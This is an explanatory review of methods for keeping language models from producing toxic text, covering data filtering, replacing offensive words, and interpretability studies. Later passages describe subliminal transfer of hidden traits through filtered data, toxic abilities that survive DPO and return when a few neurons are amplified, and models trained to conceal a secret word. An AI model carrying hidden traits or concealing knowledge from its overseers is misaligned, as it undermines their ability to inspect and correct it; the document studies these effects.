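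The method is sensitive to its settings, though. When the researchers selected only the high-scoring tokens and not their neighbours, Pythia-410M scored 0.43, about the same as with the word list. With two neighbours on each side, the result was just as poor, probably because harmless tokens used up the 2%. A penalty stronger than $\lambda = 1$ made models repeat tokens endlessly. The researchers also used Detoxify both to choose the toxic examples and to score the results, which gave the method an advantage because it directly targeted what the test measured.

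The penalty raises perplexity more than filtering does, from 18.7 to 22.2 for Pythia-1B and from 17.8 to 23.0 for the Llama model. Applying the penalty later, as additional training for a finished model, avoided almost all of this increase and still reduced toxicity by a factor of four to eight. Coalson and colleagues consider the method impractical for now on commercial models, which are trained on trillions of tokens. Of the five kinds of toxicity they measured in the Llama model, insults persisted most, at 0.038. They suggest that Detoxify reacts to mild words such as "stupid" and "moron", which their method may not penalise as strongly.

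### Looking for opinions instead of words

Ngo and colleagues wanted to remove pages that express hostile views without using rude words. They wrote short statements of the views they objected to, added each one after the opening text of every document, and used a language model to calculate how probable the statement was as a continuation. If a hostile statement is a likely continuation, the page probably expresses a similar view. This method uses what one model has learned about meaning to select training data for a later model.

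They applied this filter after a word list, though not the one used for C4, and trained models with 355 million parameters on the results. Maximum toxicity was 0.93 without filters, 0.88 with the word list and 0.78 with both. The data included C4, from which Shutterstock's list had already removed the most obvious pages, so the second list had fewer of them to remove. The experiment therefore probably understates how much a word list can reduce toxicity.

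Eleven employees read samples of the documents and judged that, of those the filter marked for removal, 83% were harmless, 5.9% explained hostile views or argued against them, and 9.4% were harmful. They judged 0.7% of the remaining documents harmful. The filter marked a newspaper's rules for keeping its comment section civil when it used the statement "Antifa is anti-American".

The effect on the models' other abilities is hard to interpret. With the word list, accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 68.0% to 62.2%, a large drop, but it was 67.5% in the model trained with both filters. Removing even more pages shouldn't restore accuracy, so part of the drop may be due to chance differences between training runs. In the experiment by Coalson and colleagues, the word list reduced performance by only about one percentage point.

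### Harmless pages and missing people

A list of rude and sexual terms removes a lot of text that is neither hostile nor pornographic. Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 documents that the list had excluded from C4 and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 groups. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. The researchers didn't judge the documents' tone, so some of the other 69% may still be harmful, but the list was clearly not meant to remove medical pages that name a body part.

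Dodge and colleagues also searched for 22 kinds of reference to people's identity and measured how strongly each was associated with removal. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest association, well ahead of words for race or ethnicity. A model trained on C4 therefore learned from data in which pages about gay people were unusually likely to be missing.

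An audit by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), suggests that the pattern persists. They ran four filters over sentences from a 2024 web crawl that mention people's gender or origin. Shutterstock's list flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about people who are not transgender. It flagged 61.4% of the sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men.

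The researchers calculated these percentages only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The percentages therefore show which groups the list flags most often among those sentences, but they don't mean that it would remove three quarters of everything written about transgender people. A group's percentage also rises if the other filters flag sentences about it less often, and two of them did flag sentences about transgender people slightly less. Some of the difference may come from pornography and sex advertising, which often label people by gender and which the list is meant to catch.

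Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged. One sentence they would have kept described how audiences of the early 1970s received a Black woman who sang about sexual pleasure. The true share of wrongly flagged sentences is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

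The filters also missed some harmful text. Of about 257,000 sentences that none of them flagged, a newer safety model marked 2,948 as toxic or as misrepresenting a group. But these sentences came from documents in which some filter had flagged another sentence, so a rule that drops whole pages would have removed many of them anyway.

Filtering with a classifier instead of a word list still affects text by and about some groups more than others. Welbl and colleagues filtered with Perspective and no further word list. Their filtered models became worse at predicting all kinds of text, but the decline was larger for text about women than about men, and for tweets in African-American English than in white-aligned English. African-American English was already rare in C4, at 0.07% of documents. Perspective also rated the unfiltered model's continuations of African-American tweets as toxic more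 often than its continuations of white-aligned tweets, with a toxicity probability of 0.72 against 0.59, while human judges found almost no difference.

The same bias makes progress hard to measure. After the strongest interventions, most of the texts that Perspective still rated as very likely to be toxic were false alarms. In the output of the most strictly filtered model, 30% of the texts that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Filtering further to lower those scores could teach the model not to mention gay people.

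### Models that recognise less

Someone who wants a polite model may also want it to recognise abuse, for instance to moderate a forum. Longpre and colleagues tested whether filtering makes models worse at this. They gave each of their models further training on labelled examples from several collections of hateful and harmless text, then measured how often it rated a random hateful text above a random harmless one.

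Filtering C4 with the word list lowered the average score by 1.8%, and the strictest classifier filter lowered it by 5.2%. The strictest filter lowered the ToxiGen score only from 91.1 to 90.2, but it lowered the score on the hardest part of DynaHate, a collection of texts designed to mislead classifiers, from 84.2 to 75.6. The word list lowered that DynaHate score to 81.8. The labelled examples didn't make up for what the models had missed earlier.

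Filtered models also had less text to learn from, which could explain some of the loss, but two other results count against that as the main cause. When Longpre and colleagues instead removed the least toxic 8% of C4, recognition of toxic text improved by 1.4%, and when they removed more than half of the data because it was poorly written, recognition improved by 1.8%. The content of the training data seems to have mattered more than the amount. The model trained without the least toxic pages also produced the most toxic text of those trained on C4, so the same material apparently taught models both to recognise toxic text and to produce it.

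Welbl and colleagues found a loss of similar size using a different method. They trained a simple classifier to detect toxicity from a model's internal state, and its score fell from 0.78 to 0.73 when the model was trained on the most strictly filtered data. They note that this could weaken methods that use a model to detect toxicity in its own text, such as the description method of Schick and colleagues. Heavy filtering may therefore reduce a model's abusive output but make what remains harder to control.

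In both studies the losses from moderate filtering were small, and a developer who needs a good content moderator could train a separate model on unfiltered text. Longpre and colleagues similarly recommend choosing the filter to suit the model's purpose, and keeping toxic pages if its task is to detect them.

### From lists to classifiers

Developers began moving away from word lists early. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google used the list for T5 but later used classifiers to score conversations for LaMDA, and DeepMind used SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit pages, for Gopher and Chinchilla. Many developers don't say how they select their data, so it's hard to know how common word lists still are.

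*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre. The developers trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages, including English, Chinese and Polish. Most of the labelled examples came from the historical texts that Arnett and colleagues collected, with ratings for violence and for bias about origin, gender, religion and disability. An existing multilingual model turns each document into numbers that represent its content, and a small network uses them to estimate whether the document is toxic. A page about dogs can therefore pass even if it uses a word that is also an insult.

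The developers then removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language. Removing a fixed share makes the loss of data predictable, but the share doesn't depend on how much toxic text there is. If 1% of a language's documents were toxic, at least four out of five removals would be mistakes. If 10% were toxic, at least half of the toxic documents would stay.

The filter also skips some of the training data. The data include more than 1,800 languages, most of which have no classifier. The developers exempted code, mathematics and two collections of educational web pages, reasoning that earlier selection had already filtered them. One of those collections supplied the general English web text for the first stage of training, which was a third of the total for the larger model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn users that Apertus may still produce toxic text.

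## Replacing offensive words in training text

A developer could replace only the offensive words on a page instead of dropping the whole page. This saves the harmless text, but it also keeps the sentences from which a model learns how people insult each other.

### Three kinds of replacement

A builder can change the words in at least three ways, each of which removes more information than the one before.

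| Method | "You idiot, be quiet" becomes | What the text loses |
|---|---|---|
| One word for another throughout | You flower, be quiet | The original word |
| Many words for one placeholder | You BLANK, be quiet | Also the differences between the listed words |
| Deletion | You, be quiet | Also the sign that a word stood there |

All three leave "be quiet" in place, along with everything else on the page.

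### The relabelling argument

A model starts training with no information about what any token means. It receives each token as a number, and *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (K, Wang and colleagues, 2019) notes that this number is unrelated to the token's characters. The model has to learn how to use the token from the other tokens around it. The view that a word's meaning comes largely from the words around it is called the distributional account of meaning. People also rely on surrounding words to make sense of an invented word, such as "vorpal" in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky".

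If a model learns about a token only from the text around it, the token's label shouldn't matter. Suppose someone swaps "idiot" and "flower" everywhere in the training text, a change we call $\pi$. Each token has its own rows of numbers among the model's parameters $\theta$, which the model uses to read the token and to score it. Let $\pi\theta$ be the same parameters with the rows for "idiot" and "flower" exchanged.

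1. A model with exchanged rows treats the swapped text exactly as the original model treats the original text, so for any text $x$, $p(\pi(x) \mid \pi\theta) = p(x \mid \theta)$.
2. The errors on the two texts are therefore equal, and so are their slopes, apart from the exchanged rows.
3. Training applies the same rule to every row. If the two models match before a correction, they still match after it, and after every later one.
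4. The rows start as random numbers drawn in the same way for every token, so $\pi\theta$ is as likely a starting point as $\theta$.

Training on the swapped text therefore yields the same model with two labels swapped, apart from the chance differences between any two training runs. The swapped model outputs "flower" wherever the original would have output "idiot".

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) uses this symmetry for fully connected networks, which are simpler than language models. It also notes that the symmetry holds for several common training methods. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) proves a version of step 2 for a simplified form of attention, the mechanism language models use to relate tokens to each other.

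*Lexinvariant Language Models* (Huang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) took the idea much further by training a model whose tokens received new random numbers in every text, so none had a lasting identity. To such a model, "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" are the same phrase, because their letters repeat in the same pattern. With single characters as tokens, its perplexity after 511 characters was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model. The researchers also gave it English in a substitution cipher, and a small program that read its internal state recovered the key with 99.6% precision. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap between the lexinvariant and ordinary models closed much more slowly, since most tokens hardly repeat within one text. An ordinary model doesn't have this difficulty, because its tokens keep the same identity across texts and it sees each common one many times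 in training.

### "Flower" in a toy corpus

A builder would be more likely to replace "idiot" with "flower" than to swap the two words, which would also change every existing "flower" to "idiot". Both methods give the same result if the original text doesn't contain "flower", as in this corpus of four sentences.

| Original | After replacement |
|---|---|
| You idiot, go away | You flower, go away |
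| You idiot, be quiet | You flower, be quiet |
| You fool, go away | You fool, go away |
| You darling, come here | You darling, come here |

A model that only counts words would learn from the original text that "idiot" follows "You" half the time, and "fool" and "darling" a quarter of the time each. After the replacement, it would learn that "flower" follows "You" half the time, and that "flower" is followed by the same words that used to follow "idiot".

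| Word | Followed by "go" | Followed by "be" | Followed by "come" |
|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| fool | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| darling | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row can serve as a simple word vector. Cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, for "flower" and "fool", and 0 for "flower" and "darling". "Idiot" had the same values before the replacement, so "flower" is now an insult in this corpus.

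The replaced sentences also affect the unlisted insult, "fool". Although "You fool, be quiet" isn't in the corpus, a model that treats similar words alike will give it some probability, because "flower" occurs in that position and resembles "fool". If the builder had instead removed the first two sentences, the model would have had no example of telling anyone to be quiet.

### When "flower" keeps its ordinary meaning

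Real text is full of flowers, so the replacement gives "flower" a second meaning. Suppose a corpus contains 9,000 ordinary uses of the word and 1,000 replaced insults. If a certain context accounts for a share $a$ of the insults and a share $b$ of the ordinary uses, the proportion of insults among the flowers in that context is

$$\frac{1000a}{1000a+9000b}.$$

Suppose the training text has 1,000 uses of "flower" as a replacement for an insult and 9,000 ordinary uses. If "you" comes directly before 20% of the insults and 0.1% of the ordinary uses, "you flower" appears 200 times as an insult and 9 times in its ordinary sense, so it is an insult 96% of the time. If "that" comes before 5% of the insults and 0.5% of the ordinary uses, the counts are 50 and 45, so "that flower" could be either. The next few words usually show which is meant. For example, "that flower in accounts" is probably a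 colleague, while "that flower in the vase" is a plant. A careless replacement makes the distinction even easier, because it turns "an idiot" into "an flower", which people don't write when they mean the plant.

In 2016, some Twitter users replaced the names of ethnic and religious groups in hostile posts with ordinary words, including the names of internet companies, to get past moderation. One of these words was "Skype", which other people still used to mean the video-call service. In *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017) labelled 1,999 tweets containing such words, of which 1,048 were hateful. They trained a classifier that used the words in each tweet but ignored their order. It was right 79.4% of the time, compared with 52% for calling every tweet hateful. It missed 175 hateful tweets and flagged 236 harmless ones.

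No single term correlated strongly with the hateful label (the highest correlation was 0.149), so the classifier had to combine many weak signs. A language model should do better because it also takes word order into account. *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (2017) used the same principle to find new code words, by looking for words that function in sentences as known hate words do.

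### Disguising a whole language

K and colleagues replaced every English word at once. They trained small versions of BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in gaps in a text, on two languages each. Some versions had English as one of the two. For others, the researchers first shifted every English character to a different code, which produced a "Fake-English" that had the structure of English but shared no piece of a word with any other language.

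They then taught each model a task in English or Fake-English only and tested it in the second language. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

| Second language | Taught in English | Taught in Fake-English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3% | 70.9% |
| Hindi | 60.1% | 59.6% |
| Russian | 66.4% | 65.7% |

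The disguise lowered scores by at most 1.4 points. A model trained on English and Fake-English together, and taught the task in Fake-English, scored 78.0% in Fake-English and 77.5% in ordinary English. Scrambling the word order lowered the three Fake-English scores by 8 to 17 points. Replacing the second language with random words in their usual frequencies reduced the scores to about chance. The models had evidently connected the languages through their structure rather than through shared words.

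The disguise changed individual characters, so a tokenizer may divide the disguised text differently from the original. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) avoided this problem by adding 2,048 to each token's number, the same relabelling used in the argument.

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) later found that models don't always connect the two versions. For *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, they trained models like GPT-2 on two copies of English with separate tokens. When each copy made up half of the text, the model learned them separately. Its perplexity was 26.1, slightly worse than the 25.3 of a model trained on one copy alone with half as much text. With a split of 90 to 10, the rarer copy benefited from the other. Its perplexity was 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a model trained only on that small amount of text.

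This doesn't affect the relabelling argument, which compares two models each trained on one version of the text. It matters if a builder replaces only some occurrences of a word, for example because the list misses capitals and misspellings. The model might then learn "flower" and the leftover "IDIOT" as unrelated words. That is probably less likely with a single word than with a whole language, because "flower" and "IDIOT" would appear near the same words, while the two copies of English had no tokens in common.

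### What a placeholder stands for

Replacing all listed words with one placeholder prevents the model from learning how "idiot" differs from "imbecile", but it can still learn where an insult belongs. A model that has learned the frequencies in its training text gives the placeholder the combined probability of the words it replaced. In the earlier "You are an" example, BLANK would replace "idiot" and "imbecile" and have a probability of 0.60, while "oaf" would keep its 0.10.

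Nobody wants a chatbot to write BLANK, so the builder would probably ban it at output. The chance of an insult at this step is then 0.10/0.40, or 0.25, the same as after banning both words directly. In this idealised case, replacing the words in the training text achieves no more than banning them at output would have.

A model may even infer what a placeholder stands for. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) gave five large cities meaningless labels such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 further on about 5,000 statements per city. The statements never named the city and gave only its distance and direction from places at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked which city a label stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time, compared with 20% for choosing among the five at random. It could also use what it had inferred, for example to pick out a typical food of the city's country. It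 did this without writing out any reasoning and without any of the statements in the prompt.

This was a favourable case, because the researchers had built the data around the hidden cities. Results on other tasks were less reliable. When the model had to identify a pair of hidden arithmetic functions that had no label, it did better than chance but poorly. The researchers thought the models of the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge in this way. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they gave to both, and current models are far more capable than either.

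*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that the additional training behind such results works much like adding one fixed vector to the model's internal state. The training may mainly push the model towards something it already knows, rather than lead it to piece clues together. The extracted vectors gave less consistent results than the training itself, so this may not be the full explanation.

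On either account, GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris and only had to attach a new label to it. The same would apply to a model trained first on ordinary text and later on text with placeholders, so it might well connect BLANK with "idiot". A model never trained on text containing "idiot" could learn how to use BLANK but not which word it replaced.

### Deleting the word and keeping the sentence

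The effect of deleting an offensive word depends on the text that is left. Deleting "idiot" from "You idiot, be quiet" leaves a sentence that is still rude, while deleting it from "What an idiot" leaves a harmless fragment. The best measurements of what remains after deletion come from research on gender.

For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short biographies from the web and trained programs to predict which of 28 occupations each person had, using everything after the first sentence. The simplest program correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. The researchers then deleted first names, pronouns such as "she" and "his", and titles such as "Mr".

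The deletion left overall accuracy about the same and narrowed the gaps between men and women. But the gap was still large for some occupations, and the programs still tended to do better on whichever gender was more common in an occupation. For the simplest program, the correlation between women's share of an occupation and their advantage over men in being recognised fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

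To find out how much information about gender remained, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained other programs to predict gender from the edited biographies, using equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. Two kinds of program were right 65.5% and 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful words included "women", "husband" and "mother", which weren't on the deletion list. The researchers considered it infeasible to delete every word that had some association with gender because there were so many.

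These programs sorted text and didn't write any. Gender may also leave more traces in a biography than hostility does in a web page, since men and women may differ in what they specialise in or mention. So the figures show that deletion can leave a pattern largely intact, but they don't show how much of a tendency to insult would survive.

Gonen and Goldberg found a similar problem in word vectors. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods for removing gender stereotypes from the vectors of words such as "nurse". The first takes finished vectors and removes the part of each that lies along the direction between "she" and "he". If $u$ is that direction, with length 1, then the similarity of two words $v$ and $w$ changes from $v \cdot w$ to

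$$v \cdot w - (v \cdot u)(w \cdot u).$$

If two words have a similarity of 0.50 and each has a gender component of 0.20, removing that component completely lowers their similarity only to 0.46. "Nurse" is then no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

The second method trains new vectors that concentrate gender in a single number, which users can drop. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations and had a program divide them into two groups using only their vectors. The groups matched the words' original male and female associations almost perfectly without either method, for 92.5% of the words after the first method, and for 85.6% after the second.

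Both figures describe the most stereotyped words, so typical words would show a weaker pattern. The methods also changed vectors rather than training text. The same limit still applies to deletion, because cutting a word's links to a few listed words leaves its links to all the others.

### When nothing visible remains

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait could pass from one model to another through data that contained no reference to it. *Nature* published the study in 2026, and *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated part of it. In the basic experiment, researchers use a prompt to tell a "teacher" model that it loves a particular animal, such as owls. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards any output that contains anything else.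 The researchers train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the teacher's favourite more often than a student trained on ordinary numbers does.

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect and extended it to politicians. When the teacher was told to love Donald Trump, the share of a Qwen model's answers that named Trump rose from 0.06% to about 78%. A word filter would have found nothing to remove, and even a classifier trained to tell the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones did barely better than guessing. But the effect varied widely. Students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control students did, and a model from the French company Mistral showed almost no effect.

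In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute subliminal learning to LoRA, an efficient training method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged and learns a small addition to them. The effect depended on the size of this addition. A Qwen model's rate for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at a medium size but only to 10.3% at the largest, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also largely disappeared when the opening instructions in the test differed from those in training.

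*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight new tasks, so it seems less likely to be peculiar to number lists. In the summarising task, a preference for whales transferred almost completely and a preference for giraffes not at all. But these experiments also used LoRA, so the objection still applies. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary sentences and a filter removed keywords. Two of five traits transferred strongly, two weakly and one not measurably.

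For replaced insults, this is the weakest of the five lines of evidence. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the original attempts to pass traits between different models mostly failed, and people wrote most of the web pages that contain insults. The effect might matter if a builder took replies from a rude model, replaced the insults and trained a copy of the same model on the result. Some of the rudeness could then pass on even if the edited replies looked polite.

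### A model that has never seen the word

If the builder replaces every occurrence of a word such as "idiot" before training starts, the model never learns that word. Training only ever lowers the logit of a token that never occurs, so the model will almost never write "idiot" as a single token, and it has never seen the smaller pieces that spell the word combined in that order. For a slur that offends even in quotation, keeping the word out of the output may be most of what the builder wanted.

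Replacing offensive words works only if every part of the system learns from the edited text. De-Arteaga and colleagues noticed that a program trained on biographies without "she" gave the word a lot of weight when it appeared in a test, more than a program that had seen it in training. The program trained without "she" had started with word vectors from other web text, in which the word was common. A builder who edits only the text for a later stage of training has the same problem, because the model has already learned the words from earlier text.

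A model trained on text in which an offensive word has been replaced cannot recognise that word when a user writes it. Document filtering similarly weakens a model's recognition of abuse, and hiding single tokens in token-level filtering carries the same risk. If a user writes "My boss shouted at me and called me an idiot", the model can probably guess from the context that the unfamiliar word is an insult. If the user asks only whether "idiot" is rude, the model has almost no context to help it guess. It may not even be able to repeat the word. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved, for a simplified setting, that large models of the usual design fail to copy tokens absent from their training data, though a small change to the design corrects this.

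Swapping "idiot" and "flower" throughout the training text also creates the opposite mistake. A model trained on that text interprets "My grandmother calls me her little flower" to mean that the user's grandmother calls them an idiot.

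## What a model learns besides the word

The relabelling argument implies that a model trained on text with "flower" in place of "idiot" still learns how people insult each other. It does not establish what form this knowledge takes inside the model. Researchers study that form by reading the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and by changing those numbers to see how the output changes.

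### Two tests for a concept

A model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that is the same for that token in every sentence. A series of layers then adjusts the numbers at each position, using the tokens that came before. The adjusted numbers are the model's internal state at that position. "Bright" starts with the same vector in "You're not very bright" and "The lamp is very bright", but after a few layers the internal states differ.

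A concept here means an internal state of the model, or part of one, that passes two tests. First, different wordings of an idea must evoke the same state. Second, strengthening or weakening that state must change outputs accordingly across different wordings. A token's vector fails the first test because it belongs to a single vocabulary entry. "Idiot" has separate vectors with and without a leading space, and "not very bright" has no vector of its own.

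A state can pass the shared-state test but fail the other. For example, insults are common in careless writing, so a state that represents careless writing would respond to many different insults. Weakening that state might improve the model's spelling without reducing its insults.

A 2025 study on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a case that comes close to passing both tests. The researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and signs of liver trouble, and asked what other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, which are a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't contain the word "preeclampsia", but the model's internal state contained features (components that recur across many texts) that respond most strongly to that word. When the researchers suppressed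 these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would fit a disease of the bile ducts or gallbladder. They describe this as a single, brief case study.

### How pieces become words

If a concept can be active without its word, it can also be active when the word is split into several tokens. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which the model combines such pieces.

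Researchers trained probes, simple programs that predict a piece of information from a model's internal state. One probe predicted the token at the current position, another the token before it, and so on. At most positions, the probes were still accurate after several layers. But at the last token of a long word or a name such as "Star Wars", both the current token and the earlier ones quickly became hard to recover. The researchers call this token erasure, and suggest that the model overwrites the separate pieces with a representation of the whole word or name.

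They turned the effect into a score for any run of $n$ tokens, based on how far the probability that a probe gives to the correct token falls between layer 1 and layer 9. At each position in the run, they measured this fall for the two preceding tokens. Let $I$ be the total for preceding tokens inside the run, $O$ the total for those outside it, and $L$ the fall for the run's last token at its own position. The score is

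$$\frac{L+I-O}{2n+1}.$$

"Calgary" consists of the tokens "Cal", "g" and "ary". The sequence "g", "ary" loses points because the model also erases "Cal", which is outside that sequence, so the whole word should score higher than its parts.

The score finds plausible units but misses most of them. In 500 Wikipedia articles, it picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were words or names made of several tokens. These made up less than 2% of all such words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, but others were set phrases such as "thank you for your understanding". Nobody has a list of the units a model uses, so it's hard to tell which of the remaining sequences are errors. The evidence is also indirect, since the probes measure what disappears from the internal state and not what replaces it.

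If the interpretation is right, it helps explain why the models that Zheng and colleagues tested could read words split in unusual ways, and it would also explain how harmless pieces can form one offensive unit. The meaning of "break a leg" doesn't follow from "break" and "leg", so a model has to store it separately. The same is true of "not the sharpest tool in the box". Banning a token restricts the pieces without removing what the model has learned about the whole phrase.

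### Copying words and copying meanings

A model also needs to carry meanings from one part of a text to another. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) studied attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and found that models carry meanings partly with different heads from those that copy exact tokens.

Suppose the bird name "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The word appeared earlier in a text, and "w" has just appeared again. An attention head that copies tokens attends to the earlier "ax", which followed "w" the first time. A head that copies concepts attends to the earlier "wing", the end of the word, where the model has combined the tokens.

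To find the concept heads, the researchers took a head's output from a text in which the word had occurred earlier and inserted it into a text in which the word hadn't. They made the insertion one position before the word began and measured how much the probability of the word's second token rose. A head that raises it probably carries the whole word. The largest effect on random sequences of tokens was at least three times smaller, so these heads don't just copy several tokens at once.

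The researchers then disabled each kind of head in turn. With the concept heads disabled, Llama-2-7b became worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy text exactly. With the token heads disabled, it could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate. It could copy ordinary English words in both cases. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, while the results for an older model, Pythia-6.9b, were less clear.

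When the researchers disabled 32 token heads in Llama-2-7b and had it copy a whole sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" became "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b rewrote a four-line computer program as a single line that did the same thing. A token ban is different because it leaves all the heads working and blocks only certain outputs, but these results show that a model can lose the exact wording of a text and still reproduce most of its meaning.

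The concept heads also pass a version of the intervention test. The researchers ran one prompt that translated "child" from Spanish into Italian and another that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. When they transferred the output of the concept heads from the first prompt to the second, the model wrote the Chinese word for "child". Transferring the output of a different set of heads between translation prompts changed the language but kept the meaning.

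### Features shared across languages

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that when Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features were active in each. This overlap could be a coincidence, so the researchers also changed the features directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that they could swap the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", "small" with "hot", or one language with another, and the answer changed as expected. Each swap needed an intervention of about the same strength in every language.

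According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, the features shared across languages act more directly on English words than on words in other languages, for which the model relies more on language-specific features. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025), which trained models on different mixtures of languages, also found that internal representations are nearly identical across languages and that the choice of language emerges in the later layers.

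The overlap also grows as a text goes on. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, divided the number of features active in both the English and French versions of a text by the number active in at least one. If 80 features are active in English and 70 in French, with 50 in common, the overlap is 50/100, or 0.5. In paired paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped more than the first ones. In unrelated paragraphs they overlapped less, which counts against longer texts merely producing more accidental matches. Jermyn and Gurnee call this result preliminary.

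If insults work the same way, which these experiments didn't test, banning a list of English words blocks only some of the outputs that the concept leads to.

### Toxic directions that survive training

A ban on output does not change a model's internal states, but some training methods are meant to. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines how one such method affects toxic language in GPT-2 medium.

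*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms: A Case Study on DPO and Toxicity* first locates toxicity in the model. A probe trained on 561,808 online comments told toxic from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. The probe gave a direction, a pattern of numbers that is stronger in the model's internal state when a text is toxic. The paper then searches the model's parameters for vectors that point the same way.

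In each layer, thousands of small units called neurons each add a fixed vector $v_i$ to the internal state $x$. The amount depends on how well the state matches the neuron's trigger, another fixed vector $k_i$. The total contribution is

$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that keeps the amount near zero when the trigger doesn't match. If $e_w$ is the vector that the model uses to score token $w$, adding $m_i v_i$ changes that token's logit by $m_i\,(e_w \cdot v_i)$, leaving aside the effect of later layers.

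One neuron can raise the logits of many tokens at once. Lee and colleagues found a vector in GPT-2 that promoted "idiots", "stupid", "smug" and "whining", and another that promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". If a vector raises the logits of "idiots" and "stupid" by 1 each, both become about 2.7 times as likely relative to words the vector doesn't affect. Banning "idiots" leaves the boost to "stupid" in place.

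The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations to make the preferred one in each pair more likely and the other less likely. The table gives average Perspective scores on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and perplexity on ordinary text.

| GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Probe's direction subtracted | 0.245 | 23.6 |
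| One toxic vector subtracted | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| After DPO, seven triggers amplified | 0.458 | 23.3 |

Subtracting the probe's direction from the internal state nearly halved the toxicity score, so the direction passes the intervention test as well as the shared-state test. DPO reduced the score slightly more but hardly changed the toxic vectors. Many tiny changes elsewhere shifted the internal state so that it matched their triggers less often. When the researchers amplified the triggers of only seven toxic vectors, the toxicity returned. Lee and colleagues conclude that the training had bypassed the ability to write toxic text rather than removed it.

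An ability that a model rarely uses may do little harm. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) cut measured toxicity by more than half without a blocklist, so a behaviour can become much less common even if most of the parameters behind it remain.

### Models that may not say a word

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each to give hints about its own secret word, such as "smile", without writing it or confirming a correct guess. The training conversations contained hints about the word but never the word itself, so each version had to infer it.

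Asking the model for the word never worked, so the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an internal state from an earlier layer. This gives the tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. In one example, "smile" became highly probable in the middle-to-late layers while the model was writing a hint, then disappeared before the output.

The researchers took the five most likely tokens from one layer, excluding any the model had written. For 75% of the models, these included the secret word at least once over ten prompts. With only the most likely token, the figure was 35%. Another language model that saw only the hints did better, naming the word at least once for 95% of the models. The hints made the word easy to guess, but the result confirms that the models used what they had inferred.

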